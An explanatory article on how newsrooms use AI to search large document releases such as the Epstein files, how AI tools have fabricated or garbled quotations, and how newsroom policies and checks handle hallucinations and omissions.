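| Newsroom | Who looked for what | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Teams covering royalty, business and politics each searched for the figures on their own beat. | Its own database and search system |
| New York Times | Reporters began with about 30 names and a list of key questions. | Its own AI-assisted tools |
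| Guardian | Editors gave each reporter targets before the release, such as Donald Trump or the addresses of properties. | Giant, an internal document platform |
| Miami Herald | Julie K. Brown, who broke the Epstein story in 2018, suggested angles, and colleagues looked for separate stories. | Google's Pinpoint and Everlaw, a program for legal documents |
| Bellingcat | Volunteers in its online community chose their own subjects and had to link to a source for every claim. | A shared discussion channel |

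Four of the five started largely from people and subjects they already knew about. That was a sensible start, but it favors names that have already been in the news. Kirsten Danis, a senior investigations editor at the Times, told the Reuters Institute that "the real challenge is finding the unknowns."

A BBC listener found an email by searching the files for initials, shortened names and places. The email led the BBC to report that the former Prince Andrew appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. A search for Andrew's full name or title could easily have missed the email.

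### From a scanned page to a cited answer

The Times built the most elaborate system, which *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The system first extracted text from every page. Where a page was only a scan, it used optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into searchable characters. Another model found photographs inside the pages, and a third wrote tags and captions for them. A reporter could then search for what a photograph showed, if the caption mentioned it.

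The Times also offered semantic search, which finds pages by meaning. The software converts each page into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that pages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the reporter's search the same way and returns the closest pages, as University of Washington researchers explain about their own search engine for government PDFs. In Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*, Zach Seward, who directs the Times's AI work, gave an example from an earlier investigation. The members of an election interference group never said outright that they would spread misinformation, so a keyword search of their transcripts for those words would have failed.

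The next problem was repetition, since the department had released many pages more than once under different serial numbers. The Times wrote a program called Diff that compares the text and appearance of two pages and gives the pair a score:

score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

The added 1 prevents blank pages from producing an undefined result. Diff flags a page as a duplicate if its score with its closest match is at least 0.92, so the two similarities must average at least 0.88. Suppose the same form, filled in on two different dates, has a text similarity of 0.93 and a visual similarity of 0.90. The score is 2.83/3, or 0.94, so Diff would flag the second form as a duplicate even though the dates could be newsworthy.

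Reporters accessed all this through an agent, a program in which a language model decides what steps to take. The model turned a reporter's question into queries on three collections: the Epstein files, the Times's own archive, and other outlets' headlines about Epstein. It then wrote a report with citations, including a section on what was already public. Between 9 February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions. At least 20 of roughly 60 reports on particular subjects contributed to published articles.

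The Times told its reporters not to trust the agent's statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, to verify every finding against the cited documents, and to add their own reporting. The newspaper's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, summarizes the rule as treating outputs as "leads, not facts". Nguyen and colleagues write that most leads failed this checking.

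### Passages that the search never finds

Citations, like the timestamps in Hearst's meeting summaries, help a reporter check only what the answer includes. Suppose a reporter asks about payments to Harlan Services, the invented meter-reading company, and the files contain 40 invoices. If the tool finds 12 and describes them all correctly, its support rate is 100% but its coverage is 30%.

A reporter can find an omission in a summary of one set of minutes by reading the minutes. That is impossible with three million pages, so the quality of the search matters at least as much as the quality of the writing.

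Some tools have strict limits that users may not know about. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a comparison of ways to search company documents, tested an agent whose keyword search returned at most 30 matching files and which could read only the first 8,000 characters of each. If 3,000 files mentioned a name, that search would return 1% of them. The study also tested a system instructed to tell the user when the passages it received did not contain enough information. That is a good instruction, but a reporter could easily repeat "not in these passages" as "not in the files".

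The Times's duplicate detector, Diff, could also hide pages. From a sample checked by hand, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that it caught 86% of duplicates (its recall), but that only 28% of the pages it flagged were true duplicates (its precision). It flagged 630,316 pages, so about 450,000 were not true duplicates. That number is rough, partly because the person checking could not judge 18% of the pairs. Some of the wrongly flagged pages were different documents on the same form, and others were copies of one page with different redactions. The paper's example query leaves out every flagged page, so a reporter who relied on it would not have seen them.

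The researchers chose the 0.92 cutoff because reporters on a breaking story wanted new material without repetition. But wrongly hiding a page is usually a more serious mistake than showing a duplicate, because the hidden page may contain the only evidence of something. At a stricter cutoff of 0.97, Diff would have wrongly flagged only about 30,000 pages, but it would have caught just 26% of the duplicates. Grouping similar pages instead of hiding them would avoid much of this tradeoff.

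The Justice Department also mislabeled some records as duplicates. The FBI had interviewed a woman four times about an accusation against Trump, which he denies, but the January release included a summary of only one interview, according to OPB's *Justice Department publishes missing Epstein files involving uncorroborated claim about Trump* (2026). In March the department published the other three summaries, saying it had found 15 documents "incorrectly coded as duplicative". NPR's *Justice Department publishes some missing Epstein files related to Trump* (2026) counted 37 related pages still missing.

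### When "nothing found" is wrong

"Nothing found" is a claim about the whole collection, so a reporter needs evidence for it. A quick test is to search for something that is certainly there. Ma (2025), in *Epstein files*, reported for Fortune that in December 2025, after the department released an earlier batch, its search page returned no results for Trump, Bill Clinton, Larry Summers or Bill Gates. The batch included photographs of Clinton. Part of the explanation may be that a keyword search matches only text, so it can't find a photograph unless someone has added a caption.

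Bad scans are harder to test for because they affect only some pages. If OCR turns "Harlan" into "Harian", an exact search misses that page but finds others, so the search appears to work. A reporter can try likely misreadings, or search for something else that should be on the page, such as an address or an invoice number. Search by meaning may help with a badly scanned paragraph, but an unusual name has little meaning for an embedding to capture.

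A name redacted in one copy of a document may be visible in another. The Associated Press found several such cases, according to its report published by PBS. NPR's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) describes a document that appears six times, with different information blocked out in each version. A search for a name might match only one of the six, and a duplicate filter might then remove that one. It therefore helps to turn the filter off and look for near-duplicates of any important page that has redactions.

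Searching for nicknames requires knowledge of the people involved. The Times's example query searches for the exact text of a person's name and one variant, so someone, or the model, must supply the right variant. Listing a person's initials, nicknames, misspellings, email addresses and job titles is tedious, but newsrooms can reuse the list for every search about that person.

Some records are missing from the release. The department left out pages in foreign languages because its first reviewers couldn't tell whether they were relevant, and files that its review software couldn't open. NPR found gaps using two methods that don't depend on guessing the right search term. It found the missing interview pages by comparing serial numbers and evidence logs with the public database, according to Mediaite's *Epstein Files*. It found other gaps by comparing the original January release with what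 was later online, as NPR's *Justice Department withheld and removed some Epstein files related to Trump* explains.

The department maintained in June that it had released everything the law required. In October, CBS News' *Classified material missing from Epstein files, documents suggest* reported that pages were missing, which contradicts the department's account. A reporter can write "a search of the released files found no payment to Harlan" and give the date of the search, but would need other evidence to write "there was no payment".

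### A test of small models

Many newsrooms can't upload leaked or confidential documents to a commercial AI service. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested whether models small enough to run on a laptop could search such documents. They used a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a typical run took two to three hours. Their system had five stages:

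1. The model reads headers and short extracts, and outlines what the collection contains.
2. It uses the outline to plan five to seven lines of inquiry, with search terms for each.
3. It pursues each line separately, using search by meaning, and writes a report with citations.
4. A model scores each report for relevance and coverage, and drops those that fail.
5. The model merges the remaining reports into one briefing.

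One collection had 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment. The other had 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland, including legal filings, permits and building designs. The researchers checked each claim in the third-stage reports. To calculate their hallucination index, they gave each invented claim 1, 2 or 3 points for severity and averaged the total per report.

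| Model | Documents | Claims with support | Hallucination index | Invalid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Trump golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Trump golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |

A valid citation is weak evidence that a report is accurate. On the environment collection, every GPT-OSS citation led to a real passage, but the model's hallucination index of 22.5 means at least seven or eight invented claims per report, even if all were of the worst kind. The researchers suspect that the model drew on what it had learned about AI and the environment in training, since it did much better on the obscure golf course. Gemma ran out of memory on the golf course documents. It had a perfect support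 score but a high hallucination index, so an editor shouldn't rely on the support score alone.

False claims from the third stage passed unchanged into the final briefing because no later stage compared them with the documents. Merging reports could also add errors. Qwen, the most reliable of the three models, introduced two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation when it combined its golf course reports.

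Omissions can spread in the same way, and they are harder to trace. If the first outline leaves out a subject, the second stage may not plan a search for it, and the briefing will then not mention it. With the golf course documents, the system focused on building plans and permits and overlooked other potentially valuable material. Both models completed 100% of their planned tasks, but the researchers counted a task as complete even if the model searched and reported finding no support. The study did not measure how many relevant documents the models missed.

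These models date from 2025, and the researchers ran only a few tests. They saved the output of every stage, which is worth doing with any model. A reporter can then read the outline and search plan in a few minutes and add a missing subject before the searches begin.

### Sampling the rejected pages

A newsroom can estimate how much a search missed by reading a random sample of the pages it rejected. Suppose a search for payments to Harlan rejects three million pages, and a reporter reads 300 of them without finding a relevant one. If a share p of the rejected pages were relevant, the chance of this result would be

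(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper limit is 0.99%, the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of pages read gives roughly the same answer. So the reporter can be fairly confident that at most about 1% of the rejected pages are relevant. But 1% of three million is 30,000 pages, which is enough for many stories.

The true number could also be zero, and the reporter can't tell from the sample. If 3,000 relevant pages remained, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. To bring the limit down to 300 pages, the reporter would have to read 30,000 pages, which would take 500 hours at a minute a page.

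Targeted sampling focuses the reading where missed pages are most likely. In this example, the reporter divides the rejected pages into three groups, reads 300 from each, and again finds no missed pages.

| Rejected pages | Number | Upper limit on relevant pages |
|---|---|---|
| Financial records from the years of the contract | 20,000 | 200 |
| Pages with little readable text | 80,000 | 800 |
| Everything else | 2,900,000 | 29,000 |

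Reading 1,500 of the financial records instead of 300 would lower the limit for those records to about 40 pages. The limit for everything else would hardly change, so the extra reading would support a claim about the financial records, where payments would normally appear, but wouldn't show that the whole release is clear. A newsroom that can rank pages by relevance could also sample heavily just below the cutoff.

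Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of sample to check Diff. They labeled 400 pairs of pages, taking an extra share from those with scores near 0.92. They estimated that 1.4% of the two million unflagged pages, or about 29,000, were duplicates. The estimate seems to rest on only about two duplicates in the sample, which is why the plausible range for Diff's recall is 69% to 100%.

A sample is even more useful when it turns up a relevant page, because the reporter can work out why the search missed it, add the nickname or misspelling responsible, and search again. The reporter then needs a new sample to estimate the upper limit, because the first one was used to improve the search.

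Checking a random sample helps estimate how common errors are, but it doesn't remove errors from the pages nobody read. For files covered by a court order, federal prosecutors in New York reviewed every document that matched a known victim's name, then especially sensitive categories, and then a random sample of the rest. That is a reasonable design, and the Justice Department had other layers of review. Thousands of documents in the release still contained survivors' names, CJR reported, though it is unclear which check should have caught them.

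### Public search tools and the people they name

Volunteers have built search tools for the same files, so readers can now check some stories themselves. Jmail displays Epstein's emails in a Gmail-style inbox and has reported 25 million visitors. According to CJR, more than ten volunteers maintain it using AI coding models, and donations pay for most of it. Jikipedia turns the emails into profiles of Epstein's associates. Research Assistant, an AI tool, gives cited answers to questions about 1.4 million documents and labels its conversations "verify against source documents".

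The tools don't all contain the same files. beSpacific's *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Databases and Data Explorers* lists one with about 1.4 million documents and another with 300,271, so a search could succeed in the first and fail in the second. Some may hold files that are no longer on the official site. *DOJ DOCUMENT REMOVAL AUDIT*, from a volunteer project, estimates that the Justice Department had removed about 64,000 files by late February. The project's first automatic count was 78,234, but it lowered the figure after rechecking the links and sampling the results. A reporter should save a copy of any important document and note where it came from.

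Finding a name with these tools doesn't prove wrongdoing. The release includes everything the public sent to the FBI, and the department warns that some of it may be fake. The release also includes news clippings, which mention many people with no connection to Epstein's crimes. EpsteIn compares a user's LinkedIn contacts with names in the files, but a matching name alone doesn't establish that the contact is the person in the files.

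In February, Representative Ro Khanna read aloud in Congress six names that the department had redacted. He did not allege specific crimes. Four of the men appeared in the files only on a list of 20 people. The department later said that some of those named were "completely random people" whom the FBI had chosen for a lineup, according to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*. A tool that reports which names appear together would have linked all 20 people to the case, with an accurate citation.

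Before publishing a name, a reporter has to find out who wrote the document, why the person is in it, and whether other evidence supports the connection. An email proposing a meeting doesn't show that the meeting took place, but flight logs might help to confirm it.

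## A New York Times misquotation and the rules newsrooms have written

In April 2026, The New York Times printed an AI tool's summary of a politician's views as a direct quotation. At the time, its reporters were searching the Epstein files under instructions to verify every AI finding. The paper already had written rules on AI, as many other news organizations do. Such rules generally require journalists to check what an AI tool has written, but few if any require them to check for omissions.

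On 14 April, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the New York Times's Canada bureau chief, reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had secured a majority government. The article quoted Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling members of his party who had switched to Carney's Liberals "turncoats" in a March speech, and challenging them to resign that night and run again the next day. Poilievre never said this, as Cyca (2026) explains in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The quotation also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

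A reader named Iris asked Stevis-Gridneff about it on 15 April, in a reply on the social network Bluesky. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the words. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later. A spokesperson said the correction took so long because the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user.

In its correction note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the Times explained that AI had presented a summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation and that the reporter should have verified the tool's answer. The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre gave his "personal opinion" that constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". The false quotation changed his position as well as his tone, because it had him demanding immediate resignations when he had proposed a power for voters.

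### How a paraphrase becomes a quotation

According to the Times, Stevis-Gridneff had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it. The Times declined to name the tool, so nobody outside the paper can tell exactly what went wrong.

A language model produces quotation marks the same way it produces any other token. If it has a transcript of a speech in its context window, it can copy the speaker's words, but it isn't guaranteed to copy them exactly. If it has only a news report about the speech, which may not include the speaker's exact words, it can still write a fluent sentence and put it in quotation marks.

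A reporter can also add the quotation marks. In this invented example, the chair of the board in the Harlan case speaks at a meeting:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Recording | "I can't see myself voting for another year without that audit." |
| AI summary | The chair warned that Harlan would lose its contract without an audit. |
| Reporter's notes | Chair: Harlan will lose its contract without an audit. |
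| Article | "Harlan will lose its contract without an audit," the chair said. |

The chair was talking about one vote, but in the article the chair predicts the whole board's decision. Once the sentence is in the reporter's notes, nothing identifies it as the model's wording.

Something similar happened at Ars Technica, a technology news site, in February 2026. Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, wanted an AI tool to list references from a blog post for an outline. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. This left Edwards with a paraphrase of the blogger's words, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* recounts. In a statement that Aftermath quoted, Edwards admitted to being sick, rushing to finish, and not checking the quotations in the outline notes against the original post.

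Edwards and a colleague wrote the article themselves, so a ban on AI-written articles would not have prevented this mistake. The colleague had trusted Edwards's quotations to be accurate, as co-writers normally do.

### A rule that would have caught it

Under the Times's published AI principles, reproduced by InPublishing, any use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists", and editors must review the result. Neither requirement fits this case well. Stevis-Gridneff was using AI to find information, so there was nothing to vet beforehand. Read strictly, the first requirement would prohibit any such search, including the paper's own search of the Epstein files.

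Editorial review doesn't help much either. An editor reading the article would have seen an ordinary quotation, with a speaker and an occasion, and would have needed to ask for the recording to notice anything wrong.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has had a better rule since 2023. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* tells AP staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". Under that rule, a reporter has to find the original of a chatbot's quotation before using it, just as with a quotation from a stranger's social media post. In the Poilievre case, the tool had supplied a link to a video, so the reporter could have started by playing it. A newsroom could make the rule more specific by requiring reporters to copy quotations only from the recording or an official transcript.

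The Times has a stricter rule for freelancers. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that on 12 May the paper reminded them not to submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, or anything they had put into such a tool. The Times said the timing had nothing to do with recent events. It also told Futurism's Harrison Dupré that staff journalists have separate guidelines. According to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*, those guidelines encourage staff to use AI to summarize research papers and analyze internal documents, but prohibit using it to draft or significantly revise an article.

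The rule for freelancers would have barred the false quotation, but it didn't apply to the bureau chief. Cyca objects to this difference and says that what a bureau chief does is arguably the paper's real policy. The Times declined to tell Cyca whether its articles may include AI-generated text that someone has checked for errors.

### An invented source in Madison and a mixed-up allegation in Sacramento

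In July 2025 the Wisconsin State Journal ran a story on its Sunday front page about a development plan for downtown Madison. AI had made up a business owner, a business and a quotation in it. Later that day the paper replaced the story with a newly reported version, and it then fired the reporter, Audrey Korte, for unauthorized use of AI.

Shreiner's *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* reports that the software was Microsoft's Copilot, which the paper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed on Korte's work computer. Korte told Isthmus, a local publication, that she had received no training and no written AI policy. Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Shreiner that it is fair to expect a journalist to know some basics, but too easy to blame the journalist when an organization has no clear guidelines or training. Calling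 the business owner, which reporters know to do without an AI policy, would have exposed the error.

The Sacramento Bee did have a policy, and its reporters seem to have followed it. The Bee's owner, McClatchy, has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent, which rewrites staff stories for different audiences. A labor negotiator for the company told the Bee's union that the tool was designed to give journalists more time for original reporting. McClatchy journalists are told that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

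In April 2026 the Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who later resigned from Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version, as McClatchy requires, and missed the mistake. The paper then removed the sentence without publishing a correction, which CJR considers an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. A McClatchy executive described the problem differently, saying an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement.

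These reviewers were better placed to check a summary than most reporters are, because they knew the subject and had written the source, which was short. But if the tool attributed one woman's account to another, every detail could still have been familiar to them, and someone scanning for invented facts might find none. A useful instruction would be to check who said or did each thing, as well as whether it happened.

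### What newsrooms allow

AP has quickly expanded its permitted uses of generative AI. In 2023 its staff could experiment with ChatGPT but could not use it to create anything for publication, as Fortune (2023) also reported. AP later allowed some experiments, such as translating its stories into Spanish. Each experiment started with an AP journalist's work, and an AP journalist edited the result, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*.

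MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that a July 2026 revision allows AP journalists to use AI to summarize documents, but a journalist must review every output. AI still can't replace fact-checking or verifying sources. *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026), a news roundup of 19 October, lists an AP announcement that may concern the same revision or a newer one, so anyone borrowing AP's rules should check its website for the current text.

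Permission to summarize documents is a significant change because summaries can be harder to check than translations. An editor checking a translation of an AP story can compare it with the article an AP journalist wrote. When a model summarizes a 300-page audit, it's possible that nobody at AP has read it, so the reviewer may not know what the summary should contain.

The Guardian made a similar change in March 2026. It had barred journalists from using generative AI for text or images meant for direct publication, except in special circumstances. It now permits some limited uses, including the analysis of parliamentary documents, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi. Their *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* also describes the rules at Reuters. Editors at Bloomberg and Axios explained their own rules in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026).

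The table compares these public descriptions. A dash means that the description doesn't cover the point.

| Newsroom | What AI may do | Who checks | Against what | What readers are told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, 2023 | Cautious experiments, nothing for publication | AP journalists | AP's sourcing standards | – |
| AP, July 2026 | Summarize documents, transcribe, help with early research | A journalist reviews every output | – | – |
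| The Guardian, March 2026 | Analyze parliamentary documents, transcribe | A person oversees the work, with a senior editor's permission | – | – |
| Reuters | Process company press releases and financial data | Journalists verify AI-generated claims before publication | – | – |
| Bloomberg | Analyze large datasets, speed up research | A person is always involved | – | A clear label if AI played a significant part |
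| Axios | Suggest headlines and edits, help with data graphics, write no text | Reporters edit the suggestions | – | Axios would disclose any AI-written text if its policy changed |

The most important column for accuracy is nearly empty. A reporter told to "review" a summary of an audit could read the whole audit, follow three page references, or only check that the summary makes sense. All three might count as a review, but reading the summary alone would not catch a dropped caveat.

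Time also limits what an editor can check. Reuters can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds. An editor reading 240 words a minute can read 24 to 32 words in that time. That may be enough to compare a profit figure with a press release, but not to find a warning on the fourth page that the alert left out. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi point out that traders quickly notice wrong information, while errors in political or investigative stories may go unnoticed for months or years.

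### Do any of the rules cover omissions?

None of the rules in the table, as their newsrooms or these researchers describe them, tells a reporter to look for what a summary left out. Some newsrooms may have more detailed rules that they don't publish. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a journalism ethics center at Columbia University, told CJR that organizations often have one policy for the public and another for employees.

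The gap is easy to miss because most of these rules apply just before publication. The Poynter Institute's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which many newsrooms use as a starting point, has the same limit. In it, a newsroom promises readers that it will strive to verify anything AI creates "that you see". In an interview for *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman* (Chen, 2026), Fabrice Fries, the chairman of the news agency AFP, also described the journalist's role as deciding, verifying and publishing. AFP allows AI to assist its journalism but not to generate content.

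Suppose a reporter asks a model to summarize a council's 400-page meeting packet, and the summary leaves out a questionable contract on the consent calendar. The reporter sees nothing of interest and moves on to another town. Nobody publishes a false sentence, so a rule about checking text before publication doesn't apply. For accountability reporting, this omission may be the most harmful error the model could make.

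Eileen O'Reilly, who oversees standards and AI practices at Axios, described a use with this risk. Axios doesn't have enough people to cover every council and school board, so she would love AI to transcribe and summarize their meetings. Reporters could then check the summaries for anything important, call people and investigate. This is a sensible way to extend a small staff, but if a summary omitted a contract, reporters wouldn't know to call anyone about it.

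Two of the existing rules could cover omissions with little change. AP calls AI output "unvetted source material", so reporters can ask of it what they ask of any source, including what it leaves out. The Guardian requires a senior editor's permission, so the editor can ask how the reporter will look for missing material before the model is used. A newsroom could also add an explicit rule: "Before deciding that a record contains no story, read its list of votes and payments yourself." Reading those lists takes much less time than reading the packet, but it would miss a story in the debate.

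Research on newsroom policies suggests that the gap is common. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (Center for News, Technology & Innovation [CNTI], 2026) reviewed 30 research papers and counted 97 separate policies in the three peer-reviewed papers that examined them. Newsroom policies usually emphasized transparency, human supervision and verification of outputs, but few explained how to do these things. Some permitted "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining either word.

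CNTI also found that the policies paid more attention to generative AI than to AI used for analysis. A summary for a reporter's private use is somewhere between the two, because the software generates text but the reporter uses it to decide what is in the record. A newsroom whose policy covers only AI-written articles may therefore have no rule for these summaries.

CNTI acknowledges that newsrooms may have improved their policies since the researchers collected them. Many newsrooms also had no policy. In late 2024, about 80% of 221 journalists surveyed in the Global South said their newsroom had none.

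### Principles, rules and tests

Editors disagree about whether more detailed rules would help. Tav Klitgaard, the chief executive of Zetland, a Danish news organization, prefers broad principles because rules and recommendations about particular models soon go out of date. He told CJR that Zetland's policy was "not at all important" and that probably nobody looked at it. He thinks it matters more that staff share an editorial culture and discuss what its values mean for new tools. Alex Mahadevan similarly told Poynter (2025) that a newsroom should think about its values first and build its policies around them.

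AP's experience supports part of Klitgaard's argument. Within three years, AP replaced its ban on using ChatGPT for publishable content with new permissions, but its advice to treat AI output as "unvetted source material" is still good for a reporter using a 2026 model. Tess Jeffers, who runs newsroom AI and data at the Wall Street Journal, said the Journal aims to review its guidelines every six months or after a big change in the technology, which a small newsroom might struggle to do.

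But journalists still have to work out how to apply a principle in each case, and the Times went wrong at this step. Few journalists would dispute that quotations must be accurate, but the reporter needed to remember, on deadline, that an AI tool can put quotation marks around words nobody spoke. A specific instruction about quotations would have been a better reminder than a statement about accountability.

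Dodds raises the same difficulty with the phrase "man in the loop", which newsrooms use to promise that AI won't work alone. He asks when the person gets involved and how much oversight there is. Claudia Báez, a consultant who contributed to CNTI's review, describes Latin American newsrooms where journalists often use personal AI accounts without supervision, so human oversight exists only as a concept. At El Espectador in Colombia, AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

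Klitgaard may also be too pessimistic about whether journalists pay attention to policies. CNTI cites a study of journalists' tweets, which found that they generally followed social media rules even when the rules restricted what they could say. If AI rules work similarly, a clear instruction could change behavior. The Mexican news organization La Silla Rota built a chatbot for staff who don't want to read a policy, which answers their questions about when they may use AI. This is practical, but a chatbot could omit an exception from the policy just as it could from a contract.

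Axios and Reuters also test their AI tools. O'Reilly said Axios keeps testing whether a tool that suggests edits can also check facts. So far it misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets every month to test whether the tools that staff use or build meet the agency's standards, and it can shut a tool down. Jane Barrett, Reuters's head of product, said every journalist also takes updated AI training each year.

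Testing can measure how often a particular tool fails, which principles and rules cannot. It could also make rules more precise. For example, a newsroom that found its model usually skipped consent calendars could require reporters to read them. Nobody seems to have compared newsrooms' error rates under principles, rules and regular testing, so the case for each still rests on experience. But the principles in use include so little about omissions that a specific rule for document summaries seems worth having, even if it needs rewriting in a year.

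The Society of Professional Journalists is also revising its voluntary code of ethics for the first time since 2014, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), which calls the revision an "AI-era reboot".

Whichever approach a newsroom takes, someone has to do the checking. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still relied on human oversight as its main safeguard, but several people described tired or overloaded staff. Scroll, an Indian news site, now limits how much AI-assisted work it expects its staff to review. This rule is unusually practical because it accounts for reviewers' limited attention. Researchers have also tested whether such reviews catch errors.

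Kasper Lindskow, who heads AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told Sharma that newsrooms should have people look for patterns across many outputs as well as check each one. This could help catch omissions. A consent item missing from one summary looks like an editorial choice, but an editor who compares 50 summaries with their agendas might notice that the model always leaves such items out.

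### Article 50 and the exception for human review

European law gives publishers another reason to have people review AI text. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, organizations that use an AI system ("deployers") must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Reuters Institute says this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

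There is an exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if a person or organization also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Applied to the kinds of summary that reporters and newsletters use, the rule would probably work as follows for a publisher operating in the EU:

| Use of an AI summary | Disclosure under Article 50? |
|---|---|
| A reporter reads a summary of council minutes and publishes none of it. | No, because the publisher has not published any AI text. |
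| An automated newsletter sends out summaries that no person has read. | Yes. |
| An editor reviews the newsletter, and the publisher takes responsibility for it. | No. |
| A reporter includes an AI-written sentence in an article, and an editor approves the article. | Probably not. |

The last case resembles the Poilievre article, in which a false quotation went through a newspaper's normal editing. The exception depends on whether someone reviewed the text, not on whether the text is accurate. A publisher can also comply by labeling a summary that no one has checked. The label gives readers a reason to be careful, but they still can't tell from it whether the council approved the contract.

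The exception could encourage superficial checking, because a publisher can avoid an AI label by having someone review the text. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI governance at Czech Television and helped develop the EU's code of practice on labeling AI content, doubts that the exception will work well. She told Sharma that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" and to end up with something close to a finished article.

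A newsroom can disclose more than this. The BBC requires a journalist to approve every AI-assisted story and has introduced a label that reads "How we used AI". For a story that began with an AI summary of a public record, the label could state which record the model summarized and whether a reporter also read it. Readers would then know when nobody had checked the summary for omissions.

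## Which checks catch which errors

A wrong summary usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so rereading it rarely reveals the error. In most of the earlier cases, people found the error by comparing the text with something outside it.

| Case | Error | Check that caught it, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Concord newsletter on Memorial Field | Status error | A reporter had covered the meeting. |
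| New York Times quotation from Pierre Poilievre | Unsupported addition | A reader looked for the words in his speeches. |
| Wisconsin State Journal's business owner | Unsupported addition | A phone call to the business would have exposed it. |
| Politico's report on Roe v. Wade | Status error | Journalists knew about the ruling. The date of the cited article would also have helped. |
| FBI interviews in the Epstein files | Omission | NPR compared evidence logs with the public database. |
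| Model's lists of issues at California council meetings | Omission | Research assistants made their own lists. |

People found the omissions in the last two rows because they had a list that did not depend on the output they were checking. Such a list is worth the extra effort because omissions are common. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. *dont ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) describes a study in which models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of medical cases, and 76% of those responses were omissions.

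### Tracing claims and listing facts

To trace claims, a reporter splits the summary into single claims and finds the passage in the record behind each one. The reporter then reads the whole passage, not just the matching words, and marks any claim that the passage contradicts or that has no passage at all. Here is the faulty Harlan summary again:

> The board voted 4–3 not to renew Harlan Services' meter-reading contract, which ends on 30 June. Changing vendors would cost an estimated $180,000. Members criticized the company's billing.

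Tracing each claim to a passage in the record catches the unsupported addition, because only the billing criticism, one of the six claims, has no matching passage. In the record, the sentence about the vote also contains "unless the company files an independent audit by 1 June", and the one about the cost ends with "excluding legal fees". A careful reporter would notice that the summary dropped both caveats, but someone who only confirmed that "4–3", "30 June" and "$180,000" appear in the record would miss them.

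Tracing does this well here because the record is two sentences long. Suppose the minutes run to 40 pages, the audit condition is in an amendment 12 pages from the vote, and the board also approved a $95,000 payment to Harlan on its consent calendar. Tracing reaches only the passages that the summary reflects, so if the summary omits the condition and the payment, a reporter can confirm every claim and still miss both.

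When listing facts, the reporter goes through the record before opening the summary and writes down every vote, condition, exception, dissent, figure and date. The reporter then looks for each entry in the summary.

| Look for | Entry from the Harlan record | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Not to renew the meter-reading contract | Yes |
| Condition | Unless the company files an independent audit | No |
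| Exception | The cost estimate excludes legal fees | No |
| Dissent | Three of the seven votes went against the motion | Yes, in "4–3" |
| Figures and dates | $180,000, 30 June, 1 June | 1 June is missing |

A reporter using the list finds all three omissions. In the 40-page version, the reporter would also find the payment, as long as they read the consent calendar. But they would miss the billing criticism, because someone ticking off entries has no reason to look at a sentence that matches none of them. A reporter has to do both checks to catch both kinds of error.

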